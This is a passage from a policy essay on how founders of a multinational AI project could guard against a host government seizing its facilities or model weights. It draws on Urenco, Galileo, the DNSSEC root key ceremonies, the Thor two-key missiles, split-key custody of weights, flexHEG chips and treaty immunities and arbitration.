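(Nuclear News' *Urenco to add 2.1 million SWU of enrichment capacity* (2026) puts Eunice at 4,300 tonnes, probably the figure from before an expansion that Urenco finished in April 2026.)

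Urenco's plants are duplicates, similar enough in size that no host could seize more than about 30% of the capacity. They also depend on a shared centrifuge supplier, ETC, which Urenco owns jointly with the French firm Orano under a separate treaty that France also signed. A host that seized a plant could keep the existing centrifuges running, but it would probably need years to build good replacements without ETC.

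Placing plants in several countries protects customers' fuel supplies better than it prevents misuse. A bomb takes far less enrichment than a year's fuel for a country's reactors, so even Gronau, the smallest plant, could in principle make enough material for many bombs if a government seized it and rearranged the centrifuges. The treaty addresses that danger by requiring the governments to ensure that the joint companies never produce weapons-grade uranium, and by providing for inspections, including by the European Atomic Energy Community.

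None of Urenco's three founding governments seems to have tried to take it over in more than fifty years of operation, but none had much reason to. Britain already had nuclear weapons, Germany and the Netherlands had decided to do without them, and all three could buy what they needed. Urenco's record is therefore weak evidence that placing facilities in several countries prevented a takeover.

A host country may also want to close its plant. Germany shut its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, and a future government could close Urenco's enrichment plant there too. Urenco would lose about a fifth of its capacity but could still supply its customers. World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels* quotes the company presenting its sites in four countries as a guarantee of secure supply, so it evidently thinks customers worry about interruptions.

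If current plans go ahead, Urenco's largest plant will be in the United States by 2036. The United States is not a party to Urenco's founding treaty, the Treaty of Almelo, and has no seat on its Joint Committee. It became a host through a separate agreement with the three treaty governments in 1992. The plant, at Eunice, New Mexico, began commercial production in 2010, and Urenco says it was then the only commercial enrichment plant in the country.

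If the United States took over Eunice in a fuel crisis, the three founders would keep 74 per cent of Urenco's capacity if it happened today, or 68 per cent if it happened in 2036. They could still run their own plants but might struggle to serve American customers. Competition may be the best protection against a takeover. Orano has applied to build a plant of 7,400 tonnes in Tennessee, which would make the United States less dependent on Eunice and give the country less reason to seize it.

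### Spare control centres and copied data

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has two control centres, one in Germany and one in Italy, which are meant to back each other up. In July 2019 its navigation service went down for about a week after equipment malfunctioned at both, so having a second site does not always keep a service running.

Galileo also has a security centre with two sites. It controls access to the system and helps protect an encrypted service for governments. The main site is near Paris, and the backup was at Swanwick in southern England. After Britain decided to leave the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/115* (2018) moved the backup to Spain because of rules on classified information and limits on exporting cryptographic equipment. Representatives of the member states had approved the move by a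 large majority a few days earlier, according to GPS World's *Brexit fallout*. The Spanish site was to open with limited facilities in March 2018 and be fully operational a year later. Le Journal de l'Aviation later reported that the transfer had taken place.

The move was easy partly because Swanwick was not yet fully operational and had one full-time employee, while the French site had been complete since 2017. The other members could replace the host on their own terms. They had several candidates, and the Commission chose Spain partly because it accepted the hosting agreement and granted extra privileges. Britain does not appear to have tried to keep the centre, so the case is not evidence of what would happen if a host resisted. If the main site had been in Britain, the Commission would probably have had to bargain for its use until a new one was ready.

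A host country has less influence when the other members can replace its facility. Britain hosted a Galileo security site and gained almost no bargaining power from it. A government that wants lasting influence will prefer to host something the other members can't duplicate, and they should avoid giving it such a facility.

A spare control centre is also riskier than a spare factory. A host that seizes a factory gains only that factory's share of production, but a host that seizes a centre built to run every satellite in an emergency can control them all. The other members need a way to lock the centre out, for instance by changing the secret keys that the satellites accept.

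Copied data creates a similar problem. Swift, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, used to store every message on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed data from the company, as the European Parliament's *EU/USA agreement* (2010) recounts. From January 2010 Swift kept messages between European countries only in Europe, partly to meet privacy concerns, which put much of the data the Treasury had been receiving beyond the reach of its subpoenas. The United States then had to negotiate for access. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement by 378 votes to 196, according to Hunton's *European Parliament Rejects the SWIFT Agreement*, but approved a second in July 2010. Under the second agreement, the authorities can require Swift to hand over data held in Europe for counterterrorism,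 and data at the American centre is still open to subpoenas, as Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* explains. The move gave European institutions a say in American access but did not end it. It also did not protect Swift from American sanctions. In November 2018 the company suspended some Iranian banks after the US government warned that it might otherwise face sanctions, although the European Union had tried to bar it from complying, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018).

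### When the East African Community broke up

Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda ran their railways, harbours, airline, post offices and telephones jointly through the East African Community. Mwase describes years of complaints about imbalances between the members and breaches of the Community's treaty before it collapsed in mid-1977. Each government then ran whatever stood on its own territory. Kenya did best because it had most of the assets, including the airline's base and the headquarters of the railways and of the posts and telegraphs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Jealousies smolder as failed East African Community tries to close books*.

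Victor Umbricht, a Swiss banker, mediated for the United Nations. He and 42 experts spent two years travelling through the region, counting railway wagons, valuing harbours and looking for ships on Lake Victoria. The three governments signed a settlement in May 1984, about seven years after the East African Community collapsed. Tanzania's *East African Community Mediation Agreement Act* (1987) reproduces the settlement's main terms, which cover net assets of $1,433 million.

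| Millions of US dollars | Kenya | Tanzania | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net assets on its territory | 746.4 (52%) | 504.8 (35%) | 181.4 (13%) |
| Agreed share | 601.7 (42%) | 458.4 (32%) | 372.5 (26%) |
| Excess or shortfall | +144.7 | +46.4 | −191.1 |

Almost everything stayed where it was. Kenya had to hand over some coaches and wagons and pay $120,000 for equipment. For the rest, Kenya and Tanzania owed Uganda compensation. They could pay it in hard currency, goods or services, by financing projects, or by setting off other claims. They also owed 7 per cent interest on the unpaid part, which was about $13 million a year on the full sum.

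Location helped the hosts twice, because they kept the assets and the agreement also took location into account in setting the shares. An equal division among the three states would have raised Uganda's claim from $191 million to $296 million.

A claim was also worth less to Uganda than a working railway, because two governments that were short of money would have to pay it. During the mediation, The Christian Science Monitor doubted that any cash would change hands, since all three countries were in a severe recession and Tanzania was virtually broke.

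The Community had facilities in three countries, but they weren't set up to operate without one another. Landlocked Uganda was left with a section of railway that led to other countries' harbours. Each member kept what it had and none took over the whole, so this wasn't quite capture, but it is strong evidence that when a shared body breaks up, assets go first to whoever hosts them, whatever the ownership shares. Founders could agree in advance on how to value the assets and who must pay whom. The Treaty of Almelo requires only prompt negotiations about the consequences if one of its three members leaves Urenco, which any of them has been able to do with a year's notice since 1981.

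### What spreading the facilities costs

The financial cost depends on how easily the facility can be divided. Enrichment plants divide well because they consist of many separate groups of centrifuges, called cascades. Urenco's new plant at Eunice will have 24 cascades producing 2,100 tonnes a year, or about 88 tonnes each. Gronau, at 3,400 tonnes, has the capacity of 39 such cascades, so Urenco probably loses little efficiency by having several plants. A particle accelerator can't be split up this way. A spare control centre is purely an extra cost while the main one works, and the Galileo site in Spain was expected to need up to 30 staff.

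More sites are harder to coordinate. Each host has its own safety regulator, export rules and labour law, and engineers at different sites must keep their work compatible, which Airbus failed to do with the A380's wiring. Each host also gains a reason to keep its site open. *Brexit costs Britain data center for Europe's satnav system* (2018) reported that Spain welcomed the Galileo backup centre for the roughly 100 jobs it would bring. A government that has announced new jobs will resist a later plan to close the site.

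More sites also give thieves and spies more places to try. Suppose each site has a 10 per cent chance of being successfully attacked over some period, independently of the others. With one site, the chance of losing everything is 10 per cent. With five, it falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one attack succeeds rises to 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). Five sites are therefore better for a factory, which can bear the loss of one, but worse for a secret stored in full at every site, because a single theft is enough to expose it.

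In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Urenco's plants kept working, but the balance between the countries hosting them could not undo the theft. An AI project that kept a complete copy of its model weights in each of five countries would run the same risk, and any of the five hosts could steal the weights.

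## Holding keys in parts

The owners of an AI project could encrypt the model weights and divide the key among themselves, instead of keeping a readable copy in each country. Under this arrangement, called split custody or k-of-n custody, each of *n* holders has one part of a key or permission, and at least *k* of them must act together to use it.

Splitting a key among members can be a stronger protection than a vote. A member that controls the machines can ignore a vote it loses, but it can't open an encrypted file without enough parts of the key, however many police or engineers it has.

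### How to divide a secret

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method, secret sharing, in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, whose height at *x* = 0 is the secret. Three holders each receive a different point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16).

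Any two holders can recover the secret. The line rises by 6 over the two steps from the first point to the third, so its slope is 3. One step back from (1, 10) gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. A holder with only one point can't do this, because lines of every slope pass through it. To require three holders, the person dividing the secret would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Higher thresholds need curves with more terms.

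In ordinary arithmetic, one share still reveals something about the secret. If the holder of (2, 13) knows that the slope is a whole number, they can work out that the secret is odd, because it is 13 minus an even number. Real systems avoid this with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 17 hours, numbered 0 to 16, the three shares stay the same, but every secret from 0 to 16 fits the point (2, 13) with exactly one slope. If the secret were 8, the slope would be 11, because 8 + 2 × 11 = 30, which is 13 on this clock. All 17 secrets remain equally likely, so one share reveals nothing. Real systems use a prime number far larger than 17.

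The method protects a secret only while the secret is in parts. Whoever draws the line knows the secret, and so does whoever combines the shares. Cryptographers have found ways for holders to decrypt a file jointly without assembling the key, but the decrypted file still ends up on somebody's machine.

### Start keys and stop switches

A consortium may want one device to control whether a system starts and another to stop it, and the two devices may need different numbers of key holders.

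Requiring many key holders to start a system protects against one member acting alone. If six of nine governments must agree before a model runs, a government that wants to misuse it needs five partners. However, any four governments can keep it switched off.

Forethought proposes the opposite rule for stopping a project. Its plan for a joint AI project would give the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches in the data centres, so that the United States could not take over the data centres for itself. Any one founder could then stop the project from running, even for uses that the other eight wanted, and a saboteur would need to bribe or hack only one of the nine.

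Suppose each of the nine founders has its own stop switch and a 5 per cent chance in any year of using it for a bad reason, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 37 per cent (1 − 0.95⁹). If three founders had to act together, the chance would fall below 1 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and allies would not act independently, but the difference is large enough to matter. A real takeover would probably alarm at least three founders, so one stop switch that needs three of the nine seems better than nine separate ones. Each founder could also have the right to a pause of a day or two while it looked for support.

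Engineers can build the switch in two ways. If the machines stop when they receive a signal, a host that wants to keep them running can cut the cable. If they stop unless they receive fresh permission, cutting the cable shuts them down. The second design protects better against the host, but a network failure could halt the project.

How long each permission lasts also matters. With a thirty-day permission, a host could keep using the machines for up to thirty days after its partners withdrew consent. A one-day permission would cut that to a day at most, but a day without communications would then stop the machines.

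If permission to run the machines expires and must be renewed, the key that starts them can also be used to stop them. If six of nine founders must sign each renewal, any four can stop the machines by not signing. That takes one more founder than the three-of-nine switch, and it needs no extra equipment.

### The internet's root key

The internet's Domain Name System turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, which let a resolver (the server that looks up a name) check that nobody has altered the answer. The keys at each level of the system authenticate the keys one level down. The root key has no key above it, so resolvers that check signatures must already have its public half. Anyone with the private half could sign false entries that these resolvers would accept.

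ICANN, a Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for the private half. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers looks after the key as part of the work of IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, either of which can do the signing. Foley's *KSK Ceremony 60* (2025) and *KSK Ceremony 61* (2025), two notices from IANA's key manager, place the sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

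IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven outside officers assigned to a site to take part before a device there can sign anything. Seven other people hold shares of a recovery key for the encrypted backups, and the policy requires five of them to combine their shares to restore that key. No single person or organisation may hold the whole key. The countries below come from IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*.

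| Holders | Countries | Needed to act | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven officers, Culpeper | Australia, Chile, Czech Republic, Sri Lanka, Sweden, United States, Zimbabwe | 3 | 5 |
| Seven officers, El Segundo | Brazil, Germany, Iceland, Mauritius, Philippines, Sweden, Tanzania | 3 | 5 |
| Seven recovery holders | China, Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand, Trinidad and Tobago, United States (two) | 5 | 3 |

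The 21 holders come from 17 countries, and only three are American. They are volunteers from the technical community and don't represent their governments. No one may serve who has direct ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone. Either site can sign, so signing would stop altogether only if ten of the fourteen officers refused.

The officers meet at what IANA calls ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* says there are usually four a year, and at each one the root key signs the working keys for the next three months. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says a ceremony typically takes three to four hours, and that IANA asks more than three officers to attend in case flights are delayed.

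#### What the officers can prevent

The officers would do little to stop a government that seized a site, because their smart cards stay there. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* explains that each card is kept in a safe deposit box, and the officer looks after the key to the box. IANA's policy also requires each site to store everything needed to activate the devices, and it gives all the cards the same published PIN.

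Police who occupied the building and drilled open the boxes would therefore probably have all they needed, without any crypto officer present. Drilling is practical. In February 2020, ICANN had a locksmith drill open one of the El Segundo safes after its lock failed.

The officers mainly guard against secret misuse by insiders, by watching the staff and attesting that the ceremony went properly. The recovery shares are more widely dispersed because their holders keep the cards themselves, and the holders must prove each year that they still have them. But someone who already has a working device and three officers' cards doesn't need the recovery key.

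Although the key holders are spread over 17 countries, ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires all primary operations and systems to stay in the United States, with at least two sites there. Having more than one site protects much better against an earthquake in California than against an order from the US government.

The US government had considered a design that divided control further. In *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, which dates from 2008 or earlier, several organisations would each have operated part of the root key system and held a share of the key. The design did not require all of them to be American.

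George Michaelson, the Australian officer for Culpeper, raised the question of location in April 2025, writing in a private capacity. He praised the staff but said the wider community had simply had to accept a decision made fifteen years earlier under different circumstances. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review* (2025) includes his comment, but the reviewers call the matter out of scope and promise to pass it to ICANN's board.

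#### The key change of October 2026

On 11 October 2026 ICANN replaced the root key for the second time since the system began in 2010. Four days later it announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was investigating reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated problems, including older mail servers that could no longer look up signed names and a router whose software had only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

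The change took more than two years. Staff generated the new key in April 2024, copied it to the second site in July and published its public half in January 2025. Resolvers that update themselves accept a new key only if the old one has signed it and they have seen it for at least 30 days, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains. ICANN (2026) had warned that resolvers without the new key might fail.

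Earlier attempts went less smoothly. Wessels and Arends recall in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) that ICANN put off the first change from 2017 to 2018 because some resolvers seemed not to have the new key. The pandemic then forced holders to attend ceremonies remotely. ICANN generated another key in 2023 but had to retire it because the manufacturer of the devices that protected it was about to stop supporting them. Anyone who plans to lock up an AI model for decades should expect the devices protecting it to become obsolete in that time.

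IANA's policy requires emergency procedures for when too few key holders can attend. Any system that depends on people travelling to a meeting needs similar procedures, but they also make it possible to act without the holders. A consortium should decide in advance who may declare an emergency, and it shouldn't leave that declaration to the host.

People from many countries have shared custody of the root key for sixteen years and replaced it twice without serious disruption. This is good evidence that shared custody is workable, but much weaker evidence that it prevents a takeover, because no government seems to have tried one. A stolen root key would also lose its value once others noticed, because resolver operators choose which key to trust and those abroad could install a different one. A hurried change would, however, cause far more failures than the 2026 replacement. The owners of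 stolen model weights could not make the stolen copy worthless in this way.

### Two keys for the Thor missiles

Between 1958 and 1963, Britain and the United States divided control of Thor, an American nuclear missile that could reach the western Soviet Union from England. The Royal Air Force operated sixty of the missiles in Britain, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. Under an agreement of February 1958, the two governments had to decide jointly on any launch. Firing an armed missile took two keys. A British officer held the launch key, and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead.

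This was two-of-two custody, so under the normal procedure neither government could fire an armed missile without the other. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the RAF had nearly all the missiles ready to launch. Neither government is known to have tried to bypass the other.

Thor is limited evidence about takeovers, because each government had other nuclear weapons that its partner could not lock, and so could act alone without the missiles. Britain's key let it veto the launch of sixty missiles in England, but not the use of American bombers elsewhere. Similarly, a veto over a joint AI model would do little to restrain a member that had a model of its own that was nearly as good.

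The host also had physical possession, so with enough time British engineers might have found a way to arm a warhead without the American key. Such worries were common in Washington by 1960, when members of Congress toured bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very few American guards. The United States then began to fit its weapons with coded locks, which were harder to bypass than a guard or a simple key switch.

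### The Multilateral Force

The two-key arrangement was easy to agree on because it involved only two governments, each supplying something the other lacked. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a larger scheme, the Multilateral Force, in which several NATO members would jointly own a fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles. The main version would have had 25 ships and 200 missiles, with sailors from at least three countries on each ship.

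The mixed crews proved workable in a trial where sailors from several allied navies served together on an American destroyer for more than a year. But the governments could not agree on who could veto a launch.

If every member had a veto, the Soviet Union might doubt that the missiles would ever be launched, which would defeat their purpose. If only the United States had one, the Europeans would be paying for missiles they could use only with American permission, and the United States already had plenty. A majority vote might commit the United States to a nuclear war against its will. West Germany wanted a larger say, and some American officials hinted that the American veto might eventually end. Britain's new Labour government wanted to make that veto permanent and proposed adding a British one.

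President Johnson stopped pressing for the plan in December 1964, and it soon faded. The dispute over vetoes was one cause, but France and the Soviet Union also opposed the force, and many people in Britain and the United States doubted that it had any military use. Better locks would not have saved the plan. Engineers can build a lock that needs six of nine keys or one that needs all nine, but the governments had not agreed which they wanted.

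An AI project would face a milder version of the problem. A nuclear deterrent depends on the enemy believing that its owners would use it, so every extra veto weakens it. The owners of an AI model may be content to leave it locked while they argue, unless a rival is catching up.

### Three ways to lock up model weights

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and distributing "parts" to the founders, who could unlock the weights only if two-thirds agreed. The wording doesn't make clear whether each founder would get part of the encrypted file or part of the key.

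#### Splitting the file

The simplest way to split the file is to cut it into nine slices, one for each founder. All nine founders would have to contribute before the model could run, so each would have a veto, and one lost slice could ruin the file. Each slice would also contain a usable part of the model, so a founder that obtained eight might be able to retrain the missing part for much less than the original model cost.

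Shamir's method fixes both faults, but each share must be as large as the file. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so nine shares would need 18 terabytes. That is practical for a finished model but inconvenient for one that changes every day.

#### Splitting the decryption key

It is much easier to encrypt the file once and split the key, which can be as short as 32 bytes. Each founder can then store the whole encrypted file and its own share of the key. The founders could still recover the file after an accident at one site, and a thief who took the file would still need six shares to read it.

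But when six founders combine their shares, some machine then holds the complete key and the readable weights. The founders have to trust whoever controls that machine, at least while it is running.

#### Requiring approval inside the chip

In the third approach, the weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside the chips that run the model. Each chip checks that enough founders have given valid permission before it decrypts anything, and it does not release the readable weights to the rest of the computer. Of the three methods, only this one is meant to protect the model during use. It also needs the most secure hardware, because the chip must resist tampering by a host that can work on it in a laboratory.

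### Six of nine founders

Forethought names nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Suppose each has one share of the key, and unlocking the weights takes two-thirds of the shares, or six. The United States, like any other founder, would need five partners to unlock the weights. The other eight could unlock them without the United States, with two shares to spare.

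Other thresholds would strike a different balance:

| Founders needed to unlock | Founders who can block | Lost shares the group can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of six happens to suit this list of countries well. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence closely, but together they hold five shares, one too few to unlock the weights without a chip-making country. The other four founders, which Forethought chose for their part in making chips, together hold just enough shares to block the unlocking.

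The United States might well refuse this arrangement, because the other founders could open the model against its wishes even though it pays the most. Of the 84 possible groups of six among the nine founders, 28 leave out the United States.

Shamir's method can accommodate an American veto. The founders would first split the key into two halves, both needed to unlock the weights, and give one to the United States. They would then divide the second half among the other eight members so that any five could restore it. Those members could never unlock the weights without the United States, which would itself need five of them. The United States would be the only member with a veto, which would be valuable if the others depended on the shared model and the United States had its own.

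A founder that leaves the project keeps its share of the key. The others can issue new shares of the same key, but any six of the old ones will still work. To prevent that, they would have to destroy old shares until fewer than six remain, or encrypt the weights again with a new key and delete every file encrypted with the old one. IANA dealt with a simpler version of this problem in April 2024, when it replaced two of the seven recovery holders and reissued the cards.

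As with weighted votes, a member with loyal allies needs fewer shares from others. If two small founders always followed the United States, it would need only three more shares.

### What the flexHEG papers propose

The most detailed plan for approval inside the chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Three 2025 papers commissioned by the British research agency ARIA describe it. A small "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip inside a secure enclosure. It would check that the chip followed agreed rules, prove this to outsiders and disable the device if anyone tampered with it.

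The third paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers agreements between governments. Its basic scheme lets the participants update the rules that the chips enforce, and relies on consensus among designated approvers to prevent abuse. The alternative is a supermajority, which would be k-of-n approval applied to the chips' rules rather than to a single decryption key.

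Aarne and Petrie accept vetoes as part of the design. They combine vetoes with updates that expire and a baseline set of rules, which serves as a fallback and a bill of rights. They also allow an update's expiry date to be extended when the participants disagree.

The effect of a veto depends largely on the fallback rules, which apply if the current rules expire and one approver refuses to renew them. If the fallback forbids large training runs, that refusal stops the project, whereas if it allows anything, the refusal leaves the member with the most chips unrestricted. A moderate fallback might let existing models keep running for ordinary customers but forbid new training and any export of the weights. Like EUMETSAT's fallback budget, this would keep the service running while the members argued. The founders would have to agree on the fallback at the start, when they know least about what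 the models can do.

#### Who makes the lock

A founder also has to trust the guarantee processor itself, because whoever designs it could leave a hidden way in. Aarne and Petrie suggest that mutually suspicious blocs could each supply a processor for the same device. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock down if their outputs didn't match.

This would work like Thor's two-key system, including its side effect of giving each side a veto. A bloc could stop every device by secretly programming its processor to disagree on command. The two processors would also need a shared enclosure that both blocs trusted, perhaps with one bloc's casing inside the other's.

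Inspectors would also have to watch production. One proposed check is to test about one in a thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If a cheat had altered 1,000 devices, this would catch at least one of them 63 per cent of the time. That is useful against a government that needs thousands of altered chips to train a secret model. But Aarne and Petrie warn that extracting a finished model may take only one compromised device, and random testing would catch a single altered device only about one time in a thousand. Protection against theft therefore depends much more on the other safeguards, such as guarding the factories and sending each customer a random selection of devices.

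#### How mature the hardware is

FlexHEG was still a proposal in April 2025, but some of its parts already exist. Manufacturers sell security modules and tamper-resistant casings, and some AI chips can encrypt data in use and report which software they are running. Aarne and Petrie mention open-source projects such as OpenTitan that could supply other components.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs are good enough for rival governments. Chip companies hurry to release new products and usually plan for weaker attackers than governments, and their customers can't easily judge the security. The enclosure is likely to be the hardest part, because physical protection is a less developed science than cryptography and engineers can't prove it correct in the same way. Aarne and Petrie expect that a basic version could spread fairly quickly and that a very secure one would take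 longer, but neither would have an operating record like the root key's.

A consortium founded soon would therefore have to split the decryption key with existing tools and treat approval inside the chip as a later improvement. It would be unwise to let one member host most of the machines on the assumption that the improvement will arrive in time.

### Once the weights are in use

Split custody works best for things that stay locked away most of the time. The root key is used in four ceremonies a year of up to four hours each, so it is active for perhaps 16 hours a year. A model that serves customers day and night is in use for all 8,760 hours. The root key's devices also only have to produce a few signatures, while a large model occupies the memory of many chips, all of which need the readable weights to work.

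The weights are exposed even earlier, during training, which takes place on machines in a host country. If the founders encrypt the file and hand out the shares only after training, the host will already have had the readable weights in its buildings for months. Chips that keep the weights encrypted from the first day of training would help, provided that they can resist a host with plenty of time and money. Researchers have repeatedly weakened or defeated the defences of protected processors in their physical possession.

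Spreading data centres over several countries doesn't remove this problem, because every site that runs the full model must be able to read the weights. Under Forethought's plan, half of the computing capacity would be in the United States, so the largest member would almost always have the model running on its territory.

Splitting the key still protects a finished model that the founders have decided not to use yet, and the backups of a model they are using. Expiring permissions could also stop a host from continuing to run the joint machines, if the host couldn't bypass the chips' permission checks. Neither would help once the host had copied the readable weights onto ordinary computers that don't check for permission. The other eight founders could change the key, refuse the next renewal and shut down every data centre they controlled, but the host would still have a working model.

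## Treaty immunities and arbitration

If a host state copied a joint project's model weights, the other owners would have no technical way to get them back, but they could still take legal action. Founders usually prepare for such disputes by writing immunities and arbitration into the treaty. An immunity is a promise that the body and its property will not be sued, searched or seized under national law. In arbitration, a tribunal appointed by the parties settles a dispute with a binding decision. Neither physically stops the host, so both depend on its judges, ministers and police choosing to obey.

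### What EUMETSAT's members have promised

A consortium first needs legal personality, which lets it own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Early Intelsat had none, so a court enforcing a signatory's debts might in principle have seized that signatory's share of a satellite. EUMETSAT holds property in its own name, so its members' creditors cannot claim that property.

EUMETSAT's *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2017), in force since 1989, adds further protection:

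| Protection | What it covers | Whom it mainly restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from suit and enforcement | EUMETSAT's official activities, with six exceptions | Courts and bailiffs |
| Inviolable archives | All records EUMETSAT owns or holds, including data and computer programs | Police, prosecutors and intelligence services |
| Protection of property | No requisition, confiscation or expropriation, wherever the property is | Governments and parliaments |

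These promises bind only the states that have joined the protocol, which is a separate step from joining EUMETSAT.

The six exceptions to EUMETSAT's immunity from suit are mostly minor, such as traffic accidents and court orders against an employee's salary. EUMETSAT can also waive its immunity, and its council must do so if immunity would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm the organisation. The exception for "any commercial activity" could matter much more for an AI project than for a weather agency, which does little business of that kind. If the project sold access to its model, the same wording would allow its customers and competitors to sue it.

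The ban on requisition and expropriation in Article 4 is stronger, because none of the six exceptions applies to it. The archives clause is also strong. Model weights are data, so they would easily fit the definition of archives, and a host that secretly copied them would violate the clause even if it left every machine in place.

Another clause exempts goods from import and export restrictions if EUMETSAT needs them for its official work. If the council voted to leave Darmstadt, Germany could not lawfully use its export rules to keep the equipment there. Governments restrict exports of advanced chips, so a similar clause would be valuable in AI, but only if those governments had agreed to it.

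The protocol protects the staff less well than the archives. The Director-General has immunity from arrest, and staff are exempt from military service, but no member has to grant either privilege to its own nationals. Germany could therefore arrest a German Director-General or call up EUMETSAT's German engineers without breaking these clauses, although a German court still could not try them for their official acts. If a project recruited most of its engineers from the host country, the same exception would give the host considerable power over the people who knew how to run the system.

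The protocol also has no article that makes EUMETSAT's buildings inviolable, but it allows extra agreements with individual members. Host states often promise in such agreements to keep their police out of the headquarters.

### How far a host could stretch the security exception

Article 17 of the protocol preserves each member's right to take "all precautionary measures necessary in the interests of its security". It qualifies the whole protocol, so a host could invoke it even against the ban on requisition.

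The wording of EUMETSAT's protocol does set some limits, because a state's measures must be necessary and a tribunal can decide whether they were. Some other treaties allow a state to take whatever measures *it considers* necessary, which leaves most of the judgement to the state. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, drew this distinction in 1986 in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States.

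If German police closed the Darmstadt headquarters for two days after a bomb threat, that would clearly be a precaution. If the government cut the control centre's outside connections because it suspected hackers, it would have a fair case for as long as the suspicion was reasonable. If it took over the satellites for its army during a war, a tribunal would probably rule against it, because the army would be gaining a capability and not just guarding against a danger. But Germany could use the satellites until the tribunal ruled.

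This distinction would be harder to draw for an AI project. The host could argue, perhaps correctly, that a leak of the weights would threaten its security and that it had to put the machines under military guard. But guarding the machines could also give the host everything it needed to run the model alone, so a tribunal would have to judge the guards' purpose.

The founders could narrow the exception by limiting each measure to a few days unless the other members agreed to extend it, and by letting their inspectors stay on site throughout. EUMETSAT's protocol has neither safeguard.

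### How EUMETSAT's members get a ruling

If Germany, which hosts EUMETSAT, disagreed with another member about a security measure, they would first have to try to settle it through negotiation or the council. If that failed, either could demand arbitration under Article 15 of EUMETSAT's convention. Even a small member acting alone can therefore bring a case against the host without first winning a vote.

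The procedure is as follows:

1. Each side names one arbitrator within two months of receiving the request.
2. Those two choose a chairman within another two months. The chairman may not be a national of any state in the dispute.
3. If one side names nobody, or the two arbitrators cannot agree on a chairman, either side can ask the president of the ICJ to make the appointment. If the sides cannot agree to use the ICJ's president, the job goes to the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a body in The Hague that administers such cases.
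4. The tribunal chooses its own seat and procedure and decides by majority. No arbitrator may abstain.
5. The award is final. Nobody can appeal, and the parties must comply without delay.

The stated periods add up to four months. A party that stalls can lengthen the process, because the outside authority has no deadline. If that authority took a month to make each of the two missing appointments, the tribunal would be ready after six months. A host that refuses to take part can therefore delay the case but not stop it.

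The convention sets no time limit for the hearing or the award. It also does not mention emergency orders, although the tribunal could perhaps provide for them in its own rules. A year from request to award would be fast. That is acceptable for a dispute over who pays for a satellite, but a host that had seized an AI project's computers could train a new model in that time.

The members also have no means of enforcing an award against a state. The protocol lifts EUMETSAT's immunity so that a winner can collect from it, but it does not lift any member's immunity. If a host ignored the award, the others could vote to exclude it, without counting its vote, but this would not restore their access to the building.

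### Intelsat's clauses

When Intelsat's founders set it up in 1964, they created no legal person that could hold immunities, and they dealt with arbitration in a supplementary agreement the following June. Some governments had evidently granted the consortium privileges individually by 1971, because the permanent agreement required them to keep those privileges in place until new ones took effect.

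The permanent agreement, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, gave Intelsat legal personality and a broad exemption from income and property taxes. It left most other immunities to two later texts, a headquarters agreement with the United States and a protocol for the other members. Each text had its own termination conditions, so those immunities could lapse while the main treaty remained in force.

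Its arbitration rules were better than EUMETSAT's in several ways. The member bringing the case had to name its arbitrator in the request itself, and the other side had sixty days to name one. The two arbitrators then had thirty days to choose a president from a standing panel of eleven legal experts. If they failed, the panel's chairman had ten days to choose for them. Forming the tribunal therefore took at most a hundred days, unless the other side named nobody. In that case, the panel's chairman chose an arbitrator for it, with no stated deadline. Governments elected the panel in the Assembly of Parties, where each had an equal vote.

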